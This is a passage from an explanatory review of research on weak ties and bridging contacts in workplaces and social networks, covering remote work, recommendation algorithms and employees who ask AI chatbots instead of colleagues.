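So the growth came from new pairs, and the average tie became weaker, in that the two people had fewer mutual contacts. Dispersion, which is higher when two people's mutual contacts don't know each other, also rose, by 12.5 percentage points in the paper's text and 15.4 in its table of estimates. High dispersion alone doesn't make a tie weak, and Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg had earlier used it to identify romantic partners on Facebook. But the rise in dispersion and the fall in embeddedness together suggest that many of the new ties linked separate parts of the company. If Engage had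 only added links within existing teams, embeddedness should have risen.

Attention also became more unequal. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured each person's centrality, or how well connected they are, by counting ties and by using PageRank, which gives more weight to ties from well-connected people. They summarized inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It rose by 1.3 percentage points for the count of ties and 2.6 for PageRank. Nearly all of the increase for the count of ties came from differences in how many people read an employee's words. Inequality in how many colleagues an employee read did not change.

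The people who gained were not necessarily managers. The researchers had no organization charts for the 99 companies, but they did have Microsoft's. Among the 5% of Microsoft employees with the highest PageRank on Engage, 83% had nobody reporting to them, compared with 72% of the top 5% on email and 63% on chat. Engage also connected people who were further apart in the organization chart. Two people at the same level who communicated on it were on average 11.6 steps apart, compared with 10.5 on email and 8.7 on chat. This comparison covers a single company and can't show that Engage caused the difference.

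The main doubt is about what a tie means here, since merely seeing a post creates one. A single popular post can add a thousand ties without anyone speaking to anyone, and even a reciprocal tie may mean only that two people once viewed each other's posts. If those views led to real acquaintance, private messages should eventually increase. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that ties on email and chat rose after adoption, but their estimate of about 3% is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. It gives no sign that Engage displaced email and chat. The study also didn't examine what people wrote, so its data can't show whether these ties carried unusual information, as weak ties did in Aral and Dhillon's email data.

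### Questions that strangers can see

People using a distribution list, the manufacturer's network or Engage could read a question from someone they had never met. Suppose A posts one about a faulty part, and B, in another department, replies. A and B now know of each other, though neither was looking for a new contact. A third engineer reads the exchange and avoids the fault next month. Someone in purchasing reads it and notices that two departments are buying the same bad part. If A privately asks a chatbot instead, the answer may be faster and better, but B never finds out that A has the problem, and the third engineer and the person in purchasing don't learn about the fault.

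None of these studies separated the effect of visibility from other changes, such as how much easier it became to write to many people at once. Engage affected one-to-many ties but had no clear effect on one-to-one ties, as one would expect if visibility mattered. Huang and colleagues found that private messages between people can also carry new information, but a private exchange with an AI includes no other person with whom the user could form a tie.

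People would never have asked some of their chatbot questions in public, because asking can be embarrassing, as Chow and colleagues describe. But question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow have declined since chatbots arrived, which suggests that people would have asked a fair number of these questions publicly.

A company could put its AI in a shared channel, where colleagues would still see the questions and answers. The third engineer and the person in purchasing would then learn what they learned before, and B could correct a mistake. But if the AI gives a good answer within seconds, B has little reason to write anything, and A may never know that B was reading.

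## What did remote work do to contacts between groups?

Distribution lists and Engage gave employees more ways to come across strangers. But employees stopped running into each other when the pandemic closed offices in March 2020. Researchers at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this sudden change to study ties between groups. If AI also reduces contact between colleagues, and for similar reasons, the results may show which ties would weaken first.

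### Separating remote work from the pandemic

*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) used data on the emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States. The data covered roughly the first half of 2020 and did not include what anyone wrote or said.

As in the Engage study, the researchers needed a comparison group, here to separate the effects of remote work from those of closed schools and general stress. They used the 18% of employees who had worked remotely before the company sent everyone home. These employees' place of work didn't change, so the researchers could subtract the changes in this group's behaviour from the changes among people who had just left the office.

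However, many of the employees who were already remote had colleagues in the office, and those colleagues now worked from home too. Remote work therefore partly affected the comparison group as well, and simply subtracting that group's change would have removed this part of the effect along with the effect of the pandemic. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by also using differences in how many of each person's collaborators had already been remote. In simplified form, let a be the effect of working remotely oneself, b the effect of one's colleagues doing so, and p the effect of the pandemic.

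| Situation before the mandate | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Employee and colleagues in the office | a + b + p |
| Employee remote, colleagues in the office | b + p |
| Employee and colleagues remote | p |

The first row minus the third gives a + b, the full effect of company-wide remote work. The second row minus the third gives b alone.

This comparison works only if the pandemic affected all these employees in the same way. In a research brief on the study, Holtz (2021) shows that the groups' contacts moved in parallel before the mandate and again after it. The researchers also matched employees on characteristics such as role and length of service, according to a university press release, *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). Still, people who had chosen to work from home may have been better prepared for lockdown in ways that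 the company's records don't show.

### Bridges that carried less

Most of the figures below come from *The future of information work*, an article that members of the team wrote about the results. The last figure comes from Yang and colleagues.

| Measure | Effect of company-wide remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of business groups a person was connected to | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with people in other business groups | −26% |
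| Number of ties bridging separate clusters of the network | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on those bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of time spent with weak ties | −32% |
| Total hours in meetings and calls | −5% |

According to the trade publication HRKatha, a tie counted as strong if it was in the top half of an employee's ties by hours spent communicating, and as weak otherwise.

Most bridging ties survived, but people spent a much smaller share of their time on them. If 91% of the ties remained and together received 59% of their former share of time, the average remaining tie received about a third less. In the terms of Aral and Van Alstyne's recruiting-firm study, this is mainly a loss of bandwidth. Their results suggest that such a loss reduces how much new information people receive, but the Microsoft data can't confirm this because they don't include the content of the messages.

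The network also became more static, because employees added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Connections within separate groups increased. People made more unscheduled calls but spent less total time in meetings and calls, and they used email and instant messaging more. Many employees remember having more meetings in 2020, but Yang and colleagues attribute that increase to the pandemic rather than to remote work. Calendars and call logs don't record chats in the corridor, so the study probably understates how much conversation people lost.

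Many of these changes came as much from colleagues working remotely as from an employee's own switch to remote work. Someone who stayed in the office while everyone else went home would therefore have lost contacts too.

### New ties at MIT

Microsoft's employees were spread over several sites, which made it hard to tell whether sitting near each other mattered. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) studied a single campus in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, following the email of 2,834 MIT researchers for 18 months from late December 2019. MIT halted in-person research during that period, on 23 March 2020.

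The researchers linked two people on any day when each emailed the other. They called the tie weak if it was a local bridge, meaning no third person was linked to both. When the campus closed, the number of weak ties dropped by 6.2%, or about 56 a day. New weak ties, between pairs who had not appeared in the data before, dropped by 38.7%, or about 38 each weekday. New pairs become rarer over time in a fixed group of people, but this drop was sudden and came on top of that trend.

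Carmody and colleagues found no significant difference after the move to remote work in the number of ties within or between research units, or in the size of the largest connected group. But each person's contacts changed less from one week to the next. In the first months, local bridges (ties between two people with no contact in common) disappeared mainly by triadic closure, as the two people acquired a common contact. Later, bridges disappeared because the two people stopped emailing each other.

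In both the preprint and the published article, the abstract gives the cumulative loss as more than 4,800 weak ties and the results section gives it as 5,110. This loss seems to be a sum of weekly shortfalls, in which a pair who stayed out of touch for a year would count many times, so neither figure should be read as a number of lost acquaintances. The researchers estimated the loss over 72 weeks, and 5,110 is about 71 a week, close to the drop they measured in a single day's network. The estimated loss of new weak ties was 2,930 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although MIT News' *Analysis of email traffic suggests remote work may stifle innovation* describes the lost ties as new.

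If chance meetings create weak ties, the loss should be greatest among people who work in different laboratories but have offices close together. Carmody and colleagues used weekend email to estimate what would have happened without the closure, since few people came to campus at weekends anyway. Compared with that estimate, new weak ties between different labs within 150 metres of each other fell by a cumulative 588, while beyond 650 metres there was no clear change. This supports the chance-meeting explanation, because problems such as childcare should not depend on the distance between two people's offices. Between 150 and 650 metres, the estimate was a loss of 2,073, but the range ran from a loss of 7,564 to a gain of 3,099, so a large effect at medium distances is still possible.

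New weak ties within the same lab rose by 1,765. Carmody and colleagues suggest that lab members started emailing about things they used to settle in person. The increase also shows a weakness of the daily measure, which counts two close colleagues as weakly tied on any day when nobody else exchanged emails with both of them. The researchers got very similar results when they defined weak ties by infrequent contact instead.

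MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, though many labs limited people to three days a week. The number of weak ties rose by about 68 more than at the start of the previous autumn term, with a wide margin of error (10 to 125). No more new weak ties formed than expected, but a larger share of them than expected were between nearby labs. The data end on 31 October, so they cover only the first weeks of hybrid work.

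### A model of who emails whom

To test whether proximity could explain these patterns, Carmody and colleagues built a model that chooses which pairs email each other each weekday. Each pair gets a score, and a higher score makes an email more likely:

score = Σ_Q C_Q Q if the two offices are within 150 metres, and Σ_Q Q / C_Q if they are not

The sum includes a weight Q for every description that fits the pair. Q is 80,000 if they emailed each other exactly a week earlier, for example, 90,000 if they belong to the same research unit, and 2,000 if they have never been in touch. The factor C_Q determines how proximity changes each weight. It is 2 for strangers, which makes them more likely to make contact if they are neighbours, and 2/3 for last week's contacts. A second step adds more ties, favouring people with a common contact.

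Suppose a researcher could email a stranger or a contact from last week, both in other units but with offices nearby. The stranger scores 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 and the contact scores 2/3 × 80,000, or about 53,000, so in the model the researcher is 13 times as likely to email the contact. When the campus closes, every pair counts as distant in the model. The stranger's score falls to 1,000 and the contact's rises to 120,000, so the researcher is now 120 times as likely to email the contact.

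The simulated closure removed about 65 weak ties and 47 new ones, compared with 56 and 38 in the real data. When everyone returned to campus in the model, weak ties recovered completely. That is weak evidence about real offices, because the researchers set the model's weights to reproduce the observed patterns, and reopening the campus just reverses the change that caused the drop. The model also includes only pairs who emailed each other at some point in the real data. Carmody and colleagues present it as a way to understand the mechanism rather than to make predictions.

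### What happened to ideas?

Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024), in *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, studied the ideas employees submitted to the suggestion system of HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company. The study covered more than 48,000 employees, who could propose improvements for managers and clients to evaluate. The whole company moved from the office to home and then to hybrid work, while the suggestion system stayed the same.

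Working from home did not detectably change the number of ideas per employee. During hybrid work, that number fell by 22%, from one idea about every nine years to one every twelve. Clients were about 18 percentage points less likely to rate ideas from the work-from-home period highly, but this result depends on which months the analysis includes. Gibbs and colleagues conclude only that working from home did not improve quality.

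Hybrid work did more damage than full remote work. Gibbs and colleagues suggest this is because hybrid work can leave half a team in the coffee room and the other half online, whereas everyone uses the same chat rooms when the whole team is at home. Consistent with this explanation, the number of ideas fell further in teams whose members differed more in how often they came in. But it also fell in well-coordinated teams, most of which stayed fully remote. Some of the decline during the hybrid period may be a delayed effect of the fully remote period before it. There was also no comparison group, because everyone at the company switched at once.

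In a later study of who had submitted ideas together, *Innovator Networks Within the Firm and the Quality of Innovation*, the same researchers (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2025) found that working from home barely changed these networks. But under hybrid work, people had 0.35 fewer collaborators on average, and a measure of how far they bridged separate clusters fell by 0.028, about a third of its average during office work.

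This second study also helps explain who loses when a bridge between groups disappears. Managers were about 3 percentage points more likely to accept an employee's idea if the employee's network included a strong broker, even if the two had never submitted an idea together. Among employees with the same number of collaborators, brokers' own ideas did slightly worse in the short run, perhaps because working with people from different backgrounds takes effort. Much of the benefit here went to people other than the broker, whereas Burt's theory emphasizes what brokers gain. People may therefore have too little reason to maintain such ties when contact becomes harder.

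Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied 20 million research papers and 4 million patents going back decades. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the sources it had built on. The share of disruptive papers was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Adjusting for field, team size, the individual authors and other factors made the gap much smaller (20.4% against 19.5%).

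The study also used published statements of who did what to compare the same scientists when their team was in one city and when it was spread across several. They helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when the team was in one city, but only 51% when it was spread out. People at a distance more often joined to do technical work on an idea others had already come up with. "Remote" here means in different cities, and the data end in 2020, so the study provides little evidence about colleagues who work from home for part of the week.

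Experiments on video calls have had conflicting results. Gibbs and colleagues cite work by Brucks and Levav in five countries, in which videoconferencing made ideas less creative. They also cite a laboratory study by Grözinger and colleagues that found no difference between video and in-person meetings.

### Later evidence from science and business

Remote work may also help people form ties that used to be difficult. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million scientific preprints. The share of collaborations between different institutions had been falling since 2015 but rose markedly after 2021, and the average distance between co-authors increased sharply. This is compatible with the MIT study, because video calls may be a poor substitute for meeting people in the next lab and still make it much easier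 to work with someone on another continent. Co-authorship is also a much closer relationship than an occasional email.

Venturini and colleagues found that the average number of citations preprints received in their first year had been rising but fell after 2020, even when they excluded papers about COVID-19. They suspect that the loss of spontaneous meetings reduced quality. However, Lin and colleagues had found that teams whose members were farther apart received more citations on average, and much else about scientific publishing changed after 2020.

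In *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks*, Chen, Inoue and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern between companies. They used phone locations from 2019 to estimate how often workers from different small areas of Tokyo were in the same place at the same time, then compared this with trading links among 196,317 firms. The odds of a new link the following year were 1.9% higher when the probability of meeting was twice as high, and about 6% higher when it was ten times as high. Meetings had no consistent relationship with links ending.

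Encounters in 2019 were most strongly associated with links formed in 2020, but they were also associated with links formed in 2017 and 2018, so the timing doesn't establish that the meetings came first. Some workers were probably in the same place because their firms already did business or were about to.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

These studies can predict the effects of AI only if AI would reduce contact in a similar way. At MIT, people apparently lost new ties because they no longer ran into each other. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that Engage added ties, so communicating through screens was not enough by itself to cause such losses. AI does not close buildings, and two researchers in neighbouring labs can both use chatbots and still meet at the coffee machine. We therefore can't use the 38.7% drop to estimate what AI would do. Perhaps people who ask a chatbot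 leave their desks less often and meet fewer colleagues, but we can't learn from the MIT study whether this happens.

People working remotely also still had to ask each other for help. For a Microsoft employee at home, a familiar colleague was probably the easiest person to ask, which would help explain why time shifted from weak ties to strong ones. AI removes some of the need to ask colleagues. If most everyday questions go to close colleagues, strong ties would lose the most conversation, the opposite of what happened at Microsoft. If people mainly ask AI what nobody on their own team knows, weak ties would lose more. So the effect of AI may differ from the Microsoft result in direction as well as size.

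When an employee working from home lost touch with someone in another group, nothing automatically replaced what that person knew, whereas a chatbot that takes a colleague's place at least provides an answer. AI may also leave people more time for each other. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026), a paper on how teams work across meetings, cites research in which AI assistants reduced the time people spent on email but not in meetings.

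The comparison works better for AI that changes which messages people read. At Microsoft, people kept most of their bridging ties but gave them much less attention, and a filter that favours frequent correspondents could have the same effect. *The future of information work* raises a similar concern that recommendation systems designed to maximize engagement may steer people towards their strong ties. However, designers can change a filter to favour weaker ties, whereas they can't change the distance between two homes.

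Colleagues' use of AI probably affects a worker's contacts too, as colleagues' remote work did. If B starts asking a chatbot instead of A, A gets fewer questions even if A never uses AI. A study comparing AI users with non-users in the same company could therefore underestimate the effect, as simple subtraction would have at Microsoft.

Both networks also kept most of their existing ties while forming fewer new ones. If AI mainly replaces the first question someone would have asked a stranger, the total number of ties may hardly change for a year or more. A company would have to count new ties to notice the effect, as the MIT researchers did.

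The partial recovery is harder to apply to AI-mediated communication. MIT regained some weak ties by letting people back onto campus, but employees who have stopped asking each other questions may already work in the same office.

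## Do recommendation algorithms connect separate groups or close them off?

At MIT, the distance between two offices affected whether strangers started emailing each other. Recommendation algorithms have a similar influence on social media. Some, such as LinkedIn's "People You May Know", suggest people to connect with, which changes who knows whom. Others choose posts and videos, which can bring viewers news from a distant group without connecting them to anyone in it.

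### Friends of friends

A platform that suggests people to follow has to predict which new connections its users would accept, a task known as link prediction. The usual clues are common contacts and similar interests. *WTF*, by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, lists both among the signals behind "Who to Follow", the Twitter feature they worked on. In *Who Should I Follow?*, Brzozowski and Romero recommended new people to users of a social network and found that suggestions based on some patterns of shared connections worked significantly better than those based on similar interests or behaviour.

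The simplest method suggests a contact of one of your contacts whom you don't already know. That person shares at least one contact with you, so accepting the suggestion always closes a triangle and never creates a local bridge.

The algorithm can still link separate groups. In the earlier ten-person example, where only A and B connect the two groups, each person's only friends of friends are in the other group. The algorithm would therefore suggest B to A's colleagues and A to B's colleagues, and accepting any of these suggestions would give the groups a second link.

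Real groups are rarely this complete. A large company or university contains many pairs of people who have never met but share dozens of contacts, and an algorithm that ranks people by number of common contacts will suggest them to each other first. Whether the algorithm connects separate groups or closes them off therefore depends largely on how strongly it favours people with many common contacts over people with just one.

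### What changed on Twitter

Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" feature over about a week, starting on 30 July 2010. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after it. New follows rose by 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the feature probably caused most of the increase.

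Before the launch, 72% of new follows closed at least one triangle, and afterwards 75% did. The median number of triangles closed by a new follow rose from five to seven. So the feature strengthened people's existing tendency to close triangles. But it doesn't seem to have reduced the number of new follows that closed none. Their share fell from 28% to 25%, but total daily follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million, which implies an increase from about 2.2 million to 2.4 million a day. Growth in Twitter's membership may explain part of that increase.

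Popular users gained the most. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers added new followers about 50% faster than before, while accounts with fewer than 10,000 gained roughly 15%. Su and colleagues traced this partly to the friend-of-friend method. They modelled it as two random steps, from a user to someone that user follows, and then to someone that person follows. In a random network, the chance of ending at person j is approximately

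P(j) ≈ d_j / E

where d_j is the number of j's followers and E is the number of follows in the whole network. An account with ten times as many followers therefore comes up ten times as often, which would increase everyone's followers by the same percentage. But popular accounts had been growing more slowly, by about 0.1% a day for the very largest and 0.3% for moderately popular ones. If the feature adds 0.05% a day to both, growth speeds up by half for the first and by a sixth for the second. People were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when it was one of the most popular accounts.

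Following a celebrity does little for informal brokerage, because the celebrity is unlikely to follow back or answer a question. The share of new follows that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%. The drop is small, and a few weeks of data can't show what happened later.

### Why the simulations disagree

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely change a real recommendation algorithm, so many simulate one. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared five algorithms on artificial networks of 1,000 people. In the main tests, 30% of the people belonged to a minority, and the researchers varied how much each group preferred to link to its own members. In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted one suggested link and dropped an existing link at random.

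All five algorithms raised clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts know one another. All except Node2Vec also made popular people more popular. Node2Vec represents people as points in an abstract space, places those with similar network neighbourhoods close together, and suggests the nearest person.

Ferrara and colleagues also measured each group's visibility, meaning its share of the most prominent tenth of the network. The same four algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. For three of them, the median change was close to zero, and the losses were concentrated in networks where each group preferred to link to the other. The fourth, which suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user, caused large increases and large decreases. Lower visibility makes minority members harder for outsiders to find, though a person can be a good broker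 without being prominent.

*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result for clustering. In the simulation, newcomers kept joining a network of two communities and making friends on their own while an algorithm suggested further links. Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered clustering and increased mixing between the communities, compared with the same network growing without suggestions. Suggestions based on similarity raised clustering and reduced mixing.

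Closing a triangle can lower average clustering. In the ten-person example, the average starts at 0.92. If one of A's colleagues connects with B, it falls to 0.89, because B now has another contact who doesn't know B's own colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm picked friends of friends at random, so it often suggested this kind of link. Ferrara and colleagues' version favoured people who shared many contacts with the user, and these people are more likely to belong to the user's own group. When Zhang and colleagues tried an algorithm with the same preference, clustering rose in their simulation too.

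Their results also changed over time. Friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of ties per person more equal. After the suggestions stopped, inequality rose well above what it would otherwise have been, because people who had been present for them kept their extra ties and newcomers got none. The suggested ties also led to others, an effect that a month-long study would miss. If an algorithm introduces you to someone, a friend you make next year may meet that person through you, even if the platform has switched the algorithm off by then.

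The 2026 model in Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, lets opinions change along with the network. Each person in turn accepts a suggested contact and drops an old one, then everyone's opinion shifts towards those of their contacts. The chance that the algorithm suggests person j to person i is

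P_ij = ρ H_ij + (1 − ρ) S_ij

H_ij is higher when the two people's opinions are closer, and S_ij is higher when they have more contacts in common. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much opinions count. Two other settings determine how sharply the algorithm distinguishes between candidates. One of them, η, applies to common contacts, and S_ij is roughly proportional to the number of common contacts raised to the power η. With η = 3, someone who shares ten contacts with you is 1,000 times as likely to be recommended as someone who shares one. With η = 0.4, they are only about 2.5 times as likely.

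When the algorithm strongly favored both similar opinions and common contacts, the network split regardless of which counted more. It formed two groups of similar size with no ties between them when opinions counted more, and one large group with many small ones cut off from it when common contacts did. But when the algorithm matched people strongly by opinion, adding a weak preference for common contacts kept the network connected and opinions more moderate. The weak preference probably helps because it leaves a reasonable chance of recommending people who share only one or two contacts with the user, and they are more likely to belong to another group.

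In the model, everybody accepts every suggestion and there is only one topic to disagree about. It also tracks opinions rather than useful information. Still, all three simulations suggest that recommending people based on common contacts doesn't by itself close groups off, but that strongly favoring people with many common contacts can.

Designers can change that preference. The LinkedIn experiments showed that an algorithm can create more weak ties, and *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes a randomized experiment with "Who to Follow" that drastically changed individual users' networks. But a platform that judges suggestions by how often people accept them may have little reason to make such a change. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on IBM's internal social network in which people accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often but then interacted least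 over the resulting ties.

### When the feed was mostly friends

Content recommendation on Facebook once depended on these ties, because the News Feed mainly showed what a user's friends had posted. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), most of whom worked at Facebook, used the feed to test how much new information weak ties carry. For seven weeks in 2010, they studied 253 million users and randomly hid some of the web links their friends had shared. They then compared how often users shared the links that appeared in their feeds with how often they shared the ones the team had hidden.

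People shared 0.191% of the links they could see and 0.025% of those that were hidden, so they were about seven times as likely to share a link when it appeared. Friends often read the same websites and can find the same link independently. Without the hidden links for comparison, the researchers would have counted some of these cases as links spreading between friends.

The study measured tie strength over the previous three months in four ways: private messages, comments on each other's posts, appearances in the same photo, and comments by both people on someone else's post. When comparing weak and strong ties as groups, it counted a tie as weak if there had been no interaction of the kind being measured. People were more likely to share a link from a strong tie, but they were also more likely to have shared it anyway. *Rethinking Information Diversity in Networks* (Bakshy, 2012), a summary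 of the study, reports that seeing a link from a weak tie made people nearly ten times as likely to share it, compared with six times for a strong tie.

Suppose people share 10 of every 10,000 links from weak ties if they see them and 1 if they don't, and that for strong ties the figures are 30 and 5. Seeing the links then adds 9 shares for weak ties and 25 for strong ones. If the feed shows at least three links from weak ties for every one from a strong tie, weak ties cause more sharing in total. On Facebook, weak ties were so numerous that they accounted for most of the spread on all four measures.

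This study is strong evidence about what people shared, but not about everything they learned, since they read many links without sharing them. It also defined a weak tie as a friend the user had not recently interacted with, even if the two had many friends in common.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Facebook is now largely different from the version in that experiment. Some of the best figures on the change come from an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission had argued that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. The court ruled against the commission in November 2025, finding that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube because people mostly use all four to watch videos that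 an algorithm recommends.

| Measure (United States, January 2025) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Change over two years in the share of time spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |

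The short videos, called Reels, that Meta recommends come from accounts the user has neither friended nor followed. According to one Meta document, 25% of the posts in Facebook's feed come from friends, possibly because that figure includes posts that friends reshared.

Better algorithms are only part of the explanation. The court also lists smartphones, cheaper mobile data, competition from TikTok and a decline in public posting. People now prefer to send news to a few friends or a group chat, and an internal Instagram presentation concluded that Instagram was running out of friends' posts to show. Meta stood to benefit from this explanation because the commission accused it of neglecting such posts. But the presentation was written for colleagues, not the court, and the explanation fits the growth of group chats.

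Another reason the court gives is that many friend lists are out of date. They include people from college or summer camp and "some guy they met at a party once". These are weak ties, and some of the job changers Granovetter interviewed heard about their job from an acquaintance they had forgotten. When people posted to everyone, a former colleague could learn about a vacancy even if nobody thought to tell them, but in a group chat they can see it only if someone has included them.

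Meta's experiments suggest that few users miss these posts enough to leave. Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent on the site barely changed. When Instagram gave Reels to most users, they spent almost 50% more time on the app than a comparison group without Reels. Time is a poor measure of what a weak tie is worth, because a tip about a job takes ten seconds to read. These tests were designed to measure use. To learn whether the feed connects groups or separates them, an experiment would also have to measure how many different sources people saw, how much of what they saw their contacts already had, and whether they gained or lost contacts.

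Recommendations have become more important since the trial. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter of 2026 thanks to improved recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Користувачі проводять дедалі більше часу в Instagram* (2026). A single ranking change usually has a much smaller effect. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reported that the largest update to Reels ranking so far raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

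Australia has been consulting on whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, responded that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). But in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, although the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A chronological feed also would not restore the posts that friends have stopped writing.

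### Something new, but nobody to ask

A feed of strangers' posts could be better at delivering new information than a feed of friends' posts, because an algorithm can search millions of posts from people with no connection to the user. In the ten-person example, the algorithm could show a video by one of B's colleagues to everyone in A's group, even if A and B had never met. This would help most where no broker exists and for people with few contacts.

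Recommendation algorithms may also be getting better at connecting separate groups. Zuckerberg said that Meta feeds every public Reel and Instagram post into a large language model to analyse its topic and tone. An algorithm that relies on people's reactions has little data on a post that almost nobody has seen. If a language model can identify the post's topic, the algorithm could match an obscure post from a distant group with the few people who need it.

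Meta says it aims for closer personalization. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's baker might then get excellent videos from bakers on four continents and none from the brewer next door. Every one of these videos might be new to the baker's friends, so the feed would score well on novelty even though its range of topics stayed narrow. Posts from a weak tie, such as an old classmate, aren't chosen to match the baker's interests. The classmate posts about whatever is happening in their own life, and the baker sees it because the two once shared a classroom.

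A recommendation algorithm can show people new content without giving them someone to ask about it. Suppose an engineer sees a stranger's video about repairing a machine, but the engineer has an older model. A former colleague who had posted the same tip would probably answer a message, and might know enough about the engineer's factory to warn that the repair won't work there. The stranger may have a million viewers and no reason to reply. Other viewers sometimes answer questions in the comments, as strangers did on the early email lists, and for a simple repair the video may be enough.

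The court found that users now often scroll through recommended content and send what they like to friends in private messages. Someone who sends a video to a friend who could use it is acting as an informal broker, with the algorithm as one of their sources. The friend gets the video and someone to discuss it with, though the sender may know no more about the subject than the friend does.

The video's maker may see the view count rise but learns little about who is watching. Viewers' knowledge doesn't flow back to the maker, just as nothing flows back when someone asks a chatbot privately, so the maker won't hear that a viewer has already found a better way to do the repair.

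## Do people who work with AI talk to fewer colleagues?

A chatbot competes with colleagues more directly than a video feed does, because it answers questions within seconds and can take account of the details a user types in. In surveys and in an experiment with imaginary scenarios, people said they turned to colleagues less when they had AI. But when 66 companies gave some of their employees an AI assistant, those employees answered as many email conversations and spent as much time in meetings as employees without one, and at one European company, employees with an assistant gained contacts.

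### What a question costs

People who ask a chatbot in private avoid the embarrassment of asking a colleague, don't owe anyone a favor, and don't have to wait until the colleague has time. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Jiajing Zhai and Jiayu Gina Qu in which people who sought help from AI rather than colleagues felt more independent and less indebted, and these feelings led them to seek more help from AI later.

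People ask AI some questions they would never have asked a colleague. Dean Cleavenger and Timothy Munyon found in 2015 that employees asked for help sooner when a computer system gave them more anonymity, so embarrassment had probably been holding some of them back. The number of questions people ask a chatbot therefore overstates how many conversations with colleagues it replaces.

When someone asks AI instead of a colleague, the colleague avoids an interruption. *Transforming Software Development with GenAI* (2024) notes that developers find it harder to focus when co-workers interrupt them, but generally find helping rewarding. Getting help from a colleague also leaves the asker owing a favor, which gives the two people a reason to talk again.

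Managers may also see less need to bring people together. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

### Which questions have moved

In June and July 2026, MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed over 22,000 employees in ten regions. Among those who regularly used AI, 74% said they now asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, according to FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. The survey also found that 59% asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 48% said spontaneous conversations had become rarer. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked* reports that 38% thought new employees had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships as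 a result.

The 74% includes anyone who has moved some questions to AI, whether one a month or ten a day. People may also blame AI when their office is quieter for other reasons, such as colleagues working from home. When Gallup asked more generally about collaboration, most people who use AI frequently reported no change.

In a survey of 131 software developers reported in *From Disruptions to Discussions* (Salomon, Koshchenko and colleagues, 2026), 51% said they now asked AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for, and 62% found it easier to ask AI without fear of embarrassment. Before the survey, 30 other professional developers answered short questions while they worked and at the end of the day for 5 to 12 days, giving 834 responses. The researchers also interviewed 22 of these developers. A newsletter article, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does GenAI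 change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, summarizes the results.

| What developers wanted | Whom they turned to | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| How to implement an algorithm | AI | 71% |
| Help breaking down a task | AI | 60% |
| Brainstorming options | AI | 59% |
| Clarification of business logic or requirements | Colleagues | 65% |
| How something had been done before | Colleagues | 50% |

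AI can explain an algorithm without knowing anything about the developer's company, because the algorithm works the same way everywhere. But the developer may need a colleague to explain why the company's billing system treats two customers differently. Developers also said that AI tended to give a single merged answer, whereas colleagues offered several points of view.

Only 28% of the developers surveyed agreed that interruptions had dropped, while 32% disagreed and 40% were neutral. If half of all developers had moved a large share of their questions to AI, their colleagues should have noticed fewer interruptions. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), another study of developers, similarly found that about 76% of frequent AI users did not report fewer interruptions, and that there was little or no reduction in meetings and email. Perhaps developers mostly moved quick questions to AI, or perhaps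 questions from colleagues were never the main source of interruptions.

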